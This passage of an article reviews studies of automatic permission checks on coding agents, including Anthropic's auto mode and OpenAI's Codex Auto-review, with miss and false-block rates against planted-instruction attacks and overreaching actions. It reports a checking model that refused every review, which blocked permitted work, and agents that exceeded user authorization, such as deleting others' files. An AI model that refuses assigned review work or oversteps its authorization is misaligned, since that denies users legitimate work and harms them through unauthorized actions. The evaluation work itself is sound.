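A visible failure can make reviewers more alert, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers tasks in which an agent's code sometimes had a defect that the automatic tests didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects and were highly confident in 79% of the faulty solutions they handed in. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code had come in between. These numbers are small, and the study concerned finished code, not permission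 prompts. If the effect is real, a user who has just seen three blocks may be unusually alert, so that would be a good time to ask for a decision.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can work freely on the user's project. A separate agent approves or denies its requests to act outside the sandbox.

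In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

Trębacz and colleagues estimate false blocks by checking how often Auto-review approves requests that users had approved, which it did 99.1% of the time. User approval is a doubtful standard if users approve nearly everything. When Auto-review correctly blocks a dangerous request that a tired user had approved, the test counts the block as a mistake.

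To measure misses, Trębacz and colleagues use mostly invented cases, because dangerous actions are too rare in ordinary work. Auto-review missed 9.7% of cases in which an overeager agent went too far. It missed 0.7% of attacks in a test of three serious kinds that use planted instructions. When the test also included deletion and tampering, it missed 9.8%, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious. These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real cases. Trębacz and colleagues also say that Auto-review isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, a problem for separate research on containing untrusted models.

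Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against planted instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. But only about 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so there were almost none left for it to block. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against Codex, so Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the successful attacks. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the models than about the checks. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards.

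### Missing information causes both errors

All these checks did much worse in an independent test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without mentioning that some belong to a colleague. The checks missed 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized, and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the permitted ones. The test found no statistical evidence that any of the checks could tell the two kinds of action apart.

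These miss rates don't mean that auto mode usually fails in ordinary use. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to touch and repeated the decisions, both error rates fell.

| Check | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, limits stated |
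|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The original rates differ slightly from those above because the checks don't always decide the same case the same way. Claude Code's missed 13 of 24 harmful actions the first time and 16 the second.)

Unlike a second look at refusals, better information can reduce both errors. It also helps the agents. When they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none attempted an action outside those limits. However, the stated limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always correct and complete, whereas real users will forget to mention some.

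Yang and colleagues also replaced Claude Code's checking model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5. The stronger model refused to do the second-stage review in all 197 cases, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. Misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but needless blocks rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 permitted actions. A developer who looked only at misses would have thought the broken check was an improvement.

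*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) presents each scenario in four versions that keep the action the same and change only the evidence of permission. The action is allowed in two versions and forbidden in the other two, so a check that always approves or always blocks gets half of them wrong.

These results suggest that people's attention is more useful before an agent starts than at each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, recommends that agents confirm the goal and its limits first, instead of only asking about individual actions. Users already seem to examine plans more carefully than approval prompts, and a clear limit improves every later decision. The study also recommends checkpoints that let users undo an agent's actions. These would reduce the harm when a check misses a bad action, just as retries reduce the disruption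 when a check wrongly blocks a good one.

### What developers learn after a block and after an approval

A block produces evidence almost at once, because the agent retries, gives up or asks the user, and the user may object. OpenAI tracks how often Auto-review denies requests, which commands it stops most often and how often users overrule it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, users can also appeal by picking a recent denial and approving that exact action for one retry. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse kinds of action that users are not allowed to authorise.

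After an approval, the action runs. The user can't appeal, because they usually don't know that the check made a decision. If the action does harm, people may not notice for weeks, if at all, or they may blame something else. Developers therefore learn about misses mainly from laboratory tests and attacks by hired experts, whereas they learn about wrongful blocks from everyday use. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran such attacks on auto mode, and Anthropic used the results to cut the miss rate on them from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report whether wrongful blocks rose as a result.

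Between May and June 2026, Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, assessing how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This is useful because it counts harm that a person or the check let through. But users chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if the check were no better.

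A random audit of approvals would avoid these problems, but it would be slow because misses are rare. With 50 harmful actions per 10,000, the first stage approves about 9,100 actions, of which about three are harmful. Reviewing all 9,100 at two minutes each would take about 300 hours.

A reviewer would do much better to check the actions that the first stage blocks and the second releases. About five of these roughly 811 actions would be harmful, so the reviewer could find more than half of all the misses in about 27 hours. The reviewer could do this afterwards, without interrupting anyone, and could see what each action did. Someone would still need to check a small random sample of the other approvals, because the first stage may be missing whole types of harm that never reach the second.
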